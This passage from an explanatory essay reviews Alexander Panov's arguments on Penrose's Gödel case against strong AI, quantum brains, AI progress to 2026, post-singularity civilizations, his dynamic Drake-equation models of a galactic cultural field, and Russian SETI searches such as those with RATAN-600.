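The standard objection is that the mathematician has proved only that the statement is true if the machine is sound, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician must know that the machine is sound. But the machine is assumed to contain all human mathematical reasoning, so the mathematician would have to know that this reasoning is sound. Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1960 against an earlier form of the argument. People may well reason inconsistently, as Gottlob Frege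 did when he built a system for arithmetic in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. They may also be consistent without being able to prove it. Gödel himself thought that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist even though nobody could prove that it was equal.

Panov answers a related complaint, that real computers make mistakes. He writes that anyone who raises it should show that a faulty machine can solve problems that a perfect one can't. But the objection requires only the possibility that people and machines are both fallible and both unable to certify themselves.

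He also writes the argument as a formula of logic, where P(x) means that a computer can reproduce human method x:

(∀x P(x) ⇒ ∃y ¬P(y)) ⇒ ¬∀x P(x)

In words, if "a computer can reproduce every method" implies "there is a method it cannot reproduce", then a computer cannot reproduce every method. The formula is always true, but it doesn't establish the implication in brackets, which is the disputed part. "Theorem" is therefore too strong a word for Penrose's conclusion about minds.

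### Is the brain a quantum device?

If the brain does something that no computer can, some physical process must make that possible. Penrose argued that all known physics, including quantum physics, is computable, so he looked for this process in an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it happens in microtubules.

Dubrovsky (2017), in *Критический анализ теории сознания Пенроуза–Хамероффа. Часть 2*, denies that the Penrose–Hameroff account of consciousness is strictly a theory, since its main hypotheses had not been independently confirmed in 20 years. Cells constantly assemble, take apart and move their microtubules, so it is hard to see how delicate quantum states inside them could stay isolated. Hameroff cited the effects of anaesthetics on microtubules as evidence, but those drugs act on many other structures, and Dubrovsky thinks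 ordinary biochemistry is enough to explain their effects. He also objects that quantum events, even if they occur, would not explain why experience belongs to a particular self.

Panov partly answers the objection about isolation. Kurzweil had quoted the physicist Seth Lloyd's remark that the brain is a hot, wet place, poorly suited to quantum computing. Panov points out that the two electrons in a helium atom stay entangled up to about 25,000 degrees, and that molecules of the dye fuchsin exist in a quantum combination of two structures at room temperature. These examples show that warmth alone doesn't destroy quantum states, but not that a brain can control such states across many molecules and compute with them, as his argument requires.

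Panov disagrees with Penrose about the need for new physics. Describing a quantum computer of 1,000 qubits takes about 10³⁰⁰ numbers, while all the ordinary matter in the observable universe could store only about 10⁹⁰ bits. No physically possible classical computer could therefore simulate a quantum brain. Ordinary quantum physics might be enough, and a quantum machine might one day reproduce a mind, so Panov called Penrose's conclusions too pessimistic. Dubrovsky quotes this judgement with approval.

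The compromise weakens the argument from Gödel, which concerns what a machine could do with unlimited time and memory. With those resources, a classical computer can simulate a quantum one, so the theorem applies to both. If physical limits apply to the machine, they also apply to the mathematician, who has to read and analyse the complete program of a machine as complex as all human minds together.

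*Нужна ли квантовая механика для объяснения работы мозга?* (Storozhuk, 2018) suggests that complexity could make the brain uncertain enough without quantum mechanics. That doesn't answer Penrose either, because a system can be unpredictable in practice and still be computable.

### AI since 2018

The 2018 talks are the latest statement of Panov's views on AI found for this report, and they came four years before ChatGPT. By late 2026 his forecast looked poor. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. That score was enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since solved open research problems.

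AI had also become good at parts of AI research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs and automatic tests select the best ones. It made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their total training time by 1 per cent.

These results are hard to reconcile with Panov's claim in 2013 that when a "robot scientist" discovers something, the creativity belongs to the programmer who posed the problem and decided how to solve it. People still posed the problems, but no programmer laid out the steps of the solution. Panov also thought that strong AI would need a "theory of understanding", which did not yet exist. Developers achieved these results without one, by training large networks on text and then on tasks. Panov was right to argue against Shklovsky that faster hardware would not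 be enough, since the new methods were essential. But those methods needed enormous amounts of computing, so hardware mattered more than he allowed.

AI's results in mathematics do little to test Panov's biological claims. No existing computer comes near 10²⁶ operations a second, so AI evidently doesn't need that speed to do advanced mathematics, regardless of what happens inside neurons. New proofs by AI can't refute Penrose either, however many there are, because he claims only that each sound machine misses some mathematical truth. His argument also doesn't apply to today's language models, which make mistakes and so aren't sound.

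Panov defines strong AI as covering every intellectual ability, so success in mathematics and programming does not meet his definition. But Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines be better than people at building machines, and they could be even if there were a Gödel statement they couldn't prove.

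## Civilizations after the singularity and the search for their signals

Panov's account of what follows the singularity began with the Fermi paradox. If intelligent life is common and technology advances elsewhere as fast as on Earth, the Galaxy should be full of advanced civilizations, yet astronomers have found none. Panov asks what such a civilization would look like and why people on Earth would not see it. He answers that civilizations that survive their singularity live modestly near home and share knowledge through narrow beams, which almost always miss Earth.

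Panov first argues that any civilization humanity contacts will probably have passed its own singularity, because one at our stage would be almost impossible to detect. Humanity has had the means to send messages between stars for only a few decades and has sent very few. He assumes that the scaling law holds wherever life produces intelligence, although his only evidence is Earth's record. This argument would hold without the law, as long as civilizations have a short technological youth followed by a much longer maturity.

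The rest of the argument also depends on technological civilizations being common and meeting much the same crisis. Tararoyev and Semonkina, in *Possible Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that a civilization becomes technological through a combination of random and unique factors, so technological civilizations may be rare. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, doubts that technology is the final stage of intelligence. The history of a single planet isn't enough to refute either view.

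### What survival requires

Panov argues that a civilization must restrain aggression to survive, because its weapons grow deadlier while resources run short. It must also limit consumption, put the planet's common interests above those of states and companies, and develop ecological concern until it works like a social instinct. He uses "humanism" for any cultural limit on destructive technology, including criminal law and fines, and "exo-humanism" for such limits when a civilization also applies them to its dealings with the cosmos.

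Panov sees early signs of it on Earth. Space agencies sterilize the craft they send to Mars, and in 2003 NASA destroyed its Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere to keep terrestrial microbes off the moon Europa. When NASA planned to strike a comet in the Deep Impact experiment, Marina Bai sued the agency in a Moscow court for upsetting the natural balance of the universe. She lost, but Panov noticed that many professional astronomers sympathized. Sterilizing spacecraft is weaker evidence than he suggests, since contamination could also ruin the search for life.

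Panov claims that any civilization that survives its crisis must have become more humane, though he doesn't predict that humanity will survive. He also claims that a society humane at home cannot be "primitively aggressive" abroad. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. States with good order at home have fought brutal wars elsewhere, and a civilization could get through its crisis by harsh policing, which counts as humanism in Panov's broad sense.

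### Does restraint keep up with weapons?

Panov's main evidence is Nazaretyan's law of techno-humanitarian balance, which holds that the more powerful a society's technology, the more refined the means of regulation it needs to preserve itself (Nazaretyan 2019, *Technology and Psychology*). According to Korotayev's summary (2008, *Book review*), this began when early hominids could no longer rely on an instinctive balance between aggression and inhibition, and culture had to replace it.

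In *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, Nazaretyan makes rough calculations from estimates of deaths from wars, political repression and everyday violence. They show that deliberate killings per head have fallen over the millennia, while populations became denser and weapons deadlier. The decline was very uneven, with man-made catastrophes during it, and he credits culture for the decline. In *On the Mechanisms of Moral Development in Evolutionary Historical Psychology*, he finds no direct evidence that people became less aggressive, and thinks crowding probably strengthened aggressive impulses.

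The early part of the trend is in doubt. *Violence Before Agriculture*, a review of the evidence on hunter-gatherers, traces the high estimates for the late Palaeolithic almost entirely to one site, Jebel Sahaba. *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* describes low or moderate violence in deep prehistory, a sharp increase as people settled in complex societies, and a decline under consolidated states. Rates per head may also mislead. An anthropology paper reported by International Business Times found that war deaths scale with population size, so a lower rate in a large state need not mean that its people are less violent.

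Silaghi-Dumitrescu (2018), in *Arguable Precedence for the World Wars of the Twentieth Century*, finds that wars killed no larger a share of people in the twentieth century than in the previous two thousand years. This finding doesn't show a steady decline, but Panov's argument doesn't require one. If that share stayed level while weapons became vastly more powerful, restraint roughly kept pace. Rozov (2023), in *Overcoming the Social-Evolutionary Paradox of Violence*, is less reassured, and finds moral progress hard to reconcile with the growing scale and efficiency of organized violence.

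Even with good data, the law would describe what a society needs to survive without guaranteeing that the society will develop it in time. Average death rates are also a poor guide to the chance of a single nuclear war that kills more people than all earlier wars.

### Confined to one planet, and short of discoveries

Panov thinks a technological crisis develops within decades, too quickly for a civilization to respond by expanding into space, as many people expect. Even cheap and clean mass traffic to low orbit would take more resources than anyone could gather in that time. He recalls a forecast from the 1970s of a space station for 25 to 100 people after 1985. Exo-humanism would also lead the public to resist any large reworking of comets or planets. Rockets have become cheaper since Panov published this in 2015, and the number of orbital launches per year had roughly tripled by 2024,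 but nobody has begun to settle space.

A civilization that stays on its home planet then faces the information crisis, Stanisław Lem's term for the point at which science stops being an effective leading source of new knowledge. The numbers of scientists, publications and discoveries had been doubling every 10 to 15 years. Even at the slower rate, they would grow a hundredfold in a century, which no planet can sustain for long. In 1963, Lem expected this growth to end between 1990 and 2030.

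Panov gives the most weight to cost. Each new problem tends to be harder and more expensive than the last, so a level budget produces fewer discoveries. The public then loses interest, governments cut funding, and discoveries become rarer still. He warns that this cycle could move too fast for the people living through it to understand. Ethical objections, such as those to human cloning, prevent further research. Panov sees "no serious grounds" for thinking that nature is running out of things to discover, but a false belief that it is could contribute to the same cycle.

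He then adopts the unproven hypothesis that a civilization with nothing left to learn must end. Much of his argument depends on this, because most past societies lived with little or no growth in scientific knowledge, and if a future one could do the same, it would have no urgent need for messages from other civilizations.

If it does have that need, other civilizations can supply new knowledge. Contact would also prove that somebody had survived, and would relieve what Panov calls the "shell complex", the feeling of being confined to one planet. He expects a society to spend heavily on the search only when most of its people can see the crisis, so Earth is still far from this stage.

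It is harder to explain why a civilization would transmit signals. The astrophysicist Viktor Shvartsman pointed out that senders gain no knowledge by transmitting. Panov replies that exo-humanist civilizations would do it to help others, and would pass on everything they had received, including records of civilizations that no longer exist. But a civilization could save energy by only listening, and if many did, there would be few signals to detect. Panov's argument therefore depends on surviving civilizations being generous as well as restrained.

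### From silence to contact saturation

Panov turned this picture into a mathematical model in a Russian paper of 2007. The English version, *Dynamical Generalizations of the Drake Equation* (Panov, 2017), begins with a fault in Drake's formula, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a string of probabilities and by the average time L for which a civilization communicates. The result is a single number that never changes, although the Galaxy must once have had no civilizations at all. Panov replaces it with

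n(M, τ, ω, T) = R(M, T − τ − ω) × S(M, τ + ω) × B(M, τ) × L(M, ω)

The number of civilizations at galactic time T that have been communicating for ω years, and that arose when their star, of mass M, was τ years old, is n. R is the rate at which such stars formed τ + ω years before T. S is the chance that the star still shines, B the chance of a civilization appearing at that age, and L the chance that it is still communicating. Summing n over all masses and ages gives the total. Star formation peaked in the past, and Panov's main case assumes civilizations take about five billion years to develop, so the total peaks later, near the present.

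In this version civilizations don't affect one another. Panov (2016), in *No-linear dynamics and phase transitions in the population of cosmic civilizations*, divides them into unsociable ones, whose communicating life contact shortens, neutral ones, and sociable ones, whose communicating life it lengthens. He then follows only the sociable group. Each member has a "quality" q, which averages 1 without contact, and their density ρ changes according to

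∂ρ/∂T = −Λ(q)ρ + f(T)φ(q) − ∂(jρ)/∂q

The first term on the right removes civilizations that fall silent, the second adds new ones, and the third raises the quality of those in contact. In Panov's example, a civilization of quality q lasts about 1,000 × q² years, and two civilizations of average quality can communicate across 400 light years. If contact doubles the quality of both, each lasts 4,000 years and their range grows to about 530 light years, which gives them more time and space to find other partners.

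Panov starts the calculation with an empty galaxy and slowly raises the rate at which civilizations appear. Below about 1.35 a year, in the epoch of silence, there are fewer than 2,000 civilizations and hardly any find a partner. At 1.35 a year, the chance of finding a partner reaches about 5 per cent and runaway feedback begins. The number of civilizations jumps about tenfold and each has ten partners on average, a state Panov calls contact saturation. He then raises the rate to 2.5 a year and lowers it again. Contacts continue even below 1.35 because civilizations in contact live longer, and the network collapses only when the chance of finding a partner falls to about one half. Between the rate at which the network collapses and 1.35 a year, a galaxy can be either silent or full of contacts at the same birth rate. In the 2011 version of the paper, Panov asks which of these describes our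 galaxy.

The threshold of 1.35 sociable civilizations a year is high. Panov (2020) puts the number of Earth-type planets in habitable zones at 10 billion or more in the lecture slides *Проблема SETI*. If there are 10 billion, about one in seven would have to produce a sociable civilization every billion years. The required rate depends heavily on the assumed range, because doubling the range multiplies the volume within reach by eight and would cut the rate to roughly one civilization every six years. Panov also adds up the effects of separate contacts, a simplification he thinks reasonable only when contacts are few, yet the saturated state has ten per civilization. The model shows how a sudden change could happen, but it can't be used to determine whether one has happened.

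### The galactic cultural field

Under contact saturation, at least one other civilization will almost certainly receive and relay any message. Knowledge can then survive indefinitely after the civilization that produced it is gone. Panov calls this shared and growing body of information the galactic cultural field. Civilizations don't need to converse to sustain it, which would take centuries per reply. Eventually there is too much information to relay, so civilizations select what they value most, and their selections shape the civilizations that receive them. Panov thinks the field would start to evolve by its own laws, as a level of organization above society.

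A single transmission might carry the records of millions of civilizations. Panov expects most of it to concern biology, history, literature, art and religion, because civilizations advanced enough to receive it would already know much the same physics and mathematics. The physicist Philip Morrison made a similar prediction in 1971, arguing that a society can solve scientific problems more easily than decode alien solutions. Shvartsman preferred art and games because a fragment of a work of art keeps some value, while a gap can ruin a scientific argument. Unlike Shvartsman, Panov thinks the shared sciences would be the easiest part to decode.

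Panov's reasoning here conflicts with his account of the information crisis. If science stalls because money and interest run out, it will stall at different points in different civilizations, and an older one could have much physics to teach. They would all know the same physics only if they had discovered nearly all of it, and Panov sees no serious reason to expect that.

Panov calls the work of interpreting such an archive exo-science. The philosopher B. N. Panovkin had argued that no algorithm can match the concepts of two unrelated civilizations, even if they can reply to each other. Panov answers that people can guess the meaning of one passage, test the guess on others, and keep or reject it, much as scientists treat a hypothesis. In the slides he links this ability to the argument from Gödel's theorem that he used against strong AI. He doesn't need that disputed argument, since a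 program can also guess and test without a guarantee of success.

Exo-science differs from ordinary science in that readers have to take some of it on trust. Even a correct translation may contain false claims about events that nobody on Earth can check. The work could last thousands of years, and Panov values that length as much as the results because it would give a civilization something to learn.

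### Why the sky would seem silent

In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by whether they control the energy of a planet (type I), a star (type II) or a galaxy (type III). Panov's exo-humanists belong to type I. They don't have enough energy to run beacons that transmit in all directions, and might reject such beacons anyway as harmful to their surroundings.

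According to the slides, sending 1 megawatt to each of a million stars takes 1 terawatt, about a twentieth of humanity's present energy use. A sender would want to reach a billion stars, so with 1 terawatt it would have to sweep its beams from star to star, and each star would receive a signal for a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. Breakthrough Listen, a large privately funded search, has reported on 1,327 nearby stars, observing each target for 15 minutes. If every one of those stars had a civilization sending on this schedule, with each transmission lasting much longer than 15 minutes, the search would have detected about one.

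This is a reasonable explanation of why we hear nothing, though an empty galaxy would also explain the silence. Panov claims only that the silence is compatible with a cultural field. His answer to the other form of the paradox, the absence of visitors, is weaker. Iosif Shklovsky estimated in 1978 that a civilization could occupy the Galaxy in about 10 million years, and concluded that we are practically alone. Panov's limits on expansion apply to the period just after a singularity, and he admits that the distant future is hard to forecast. To explain why nobody has arrived, those limits would have to hold for every civilization for millions of years.

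### Dangers and other paths

In assuming that the senders are benevolent, Panov also assumes that contact is safe. Tshedrin, in *Problem of «SETI – METI» as a Source of Global Risks*, surveys fears that transmissions will reveal Earth to a hostile power, that a received signal could act like a computer virus, and that the sender could be an alien AI that has replaced its makers. Tshedrin connects the virus scenario with anxiety about cyberwar on Earth. Russian-led teams sent messages to nearby stars from Yevpatoria in Crimea in 1999, 2001, 2003 and 2008. Aleksandr Zaitsev, who championed these transmissions, argued that searching is pointless if everyone searches and nobody transmits.

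Panov's SETI course covers the safety of both sending and listening, but his calculation leaves out unsociable civilizations, for which contact is harmful. A network that relays everything could spread harmful messages as well as useful ones.

Panov calls his proposal a scenario that may prove wrong. The crisis of science could be milder than he assumes, or other crises could overshadow it. Some civilizations might overcome the crisis by building AI, which looks more plausible now that AI has solved open research problems. Panov suggests that "cybernetic" and "communicative" civilizations could exist as separate types. Civilizations close to each other, for example in a star cluster, might make contact early and go on to build super-civilizations with engineering on the scale of stars. The cultural field might also be an "incubator" for super-civilizations. He therefore recommends searching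 simultaneously for faint beams and for "cosmic miracles", such as shells built around stars to collect their energy.

### What searches could find

Gindilis and Gurvits (2019), in *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space*, describe Soviet searches in the early 1970s for short, powerful pulses from any direction. Teams listened at widely separated sites, from the Caucasus to Kamchatka, so they could discard local interference, and one experiment also used a receiver on the Mars-7 spacecraft. The signals they detected came from the Sun and artificial satellites.

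Panov concludes from these surveys that no beacon within about 3,300 light years was sending pulses of more than 1.5 × 10²⁶ joules in all directions at intervals of up to about a month. One such pulse would take as much energy as humanity uses in about 200,000 years. He infers that there are no type II or III civilizations in this region, but adds three question marks. He says the searches so far provide no information about type I civilizations.

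Panov has led the Moscow-based SETI Scientific-Cultural Center since 2012. He helped start a search for alien signals with RATAN-600, a large radio telescope in the North Caucasus whose designers had such searches in mind. In *Observations within the Framework of SETI Program on RATAN-600 Telescope*, Panov, Bursov and colleagues (2019) report observing about 30 Sun-like stars repeatedly in 2015 and 2016. A single observation of a star reveals almost nothing if its inhabitants transmit only occasionally. The telescope can observe each star once a day, for 7 to 19 seconds at the wavelengths they analysed.

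They observed one star, HD 164595, on 204 days, for a total of 49 minutes. They would have detected any strong enough transmission lasting more than 54 days, but had only a 5 per cent chance of catching one that lasted four days. The same star made headlines in August 2016 because of a signal recorded the year before. According to the observatory's statement, *Monitoring of the continuum of SETI candidates with RATAN-600*, the signal was most probably terrestrial.

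The search found no artificial signal, but it could have detected only very powerful ones. Even with a dish like the one at Arecibo, which concentrates its power up to 50 million times, a sender would have needed between 2 billion and 20 trillion watts to show up in a single observation. Panov and colleagues say this is close to the power of the largest planetary radars, apparently because they compare it with a radar's effective power, which already includes the focusing. The transmitter for the 1974 Arecibo message produced about half a million watts, so RATAN-600 would have missed a copy of that message from any star on the list. *Search for activity in the centimeter band of Solar-type dwarfs* (Beskin, Chernenkov and Bursov, 2023) describes later observations of 16 nearby systems, with about 18 readings a second.

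In 2020 Panov expected that by 2025–2030 astronomers would be watching the whole sky continuously, with enough sensitivity to detect type II beacons in the Galaxy but not the weak beams of his cultural field. He estimated that a realistic chance of detecting those beams would require monitoring about a million stars continuously, with large telescopes and at every reasonable frequency. Since nobody can do that yet, he recommended waiting for direct images of Earthlike planets and then listening to the most promising ones. He had in mind images from HabEx, a proposed space telescope that might have launched in about 2035. NASA has since chosen a successor design, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, and does not expect to launch it before the 2040s.
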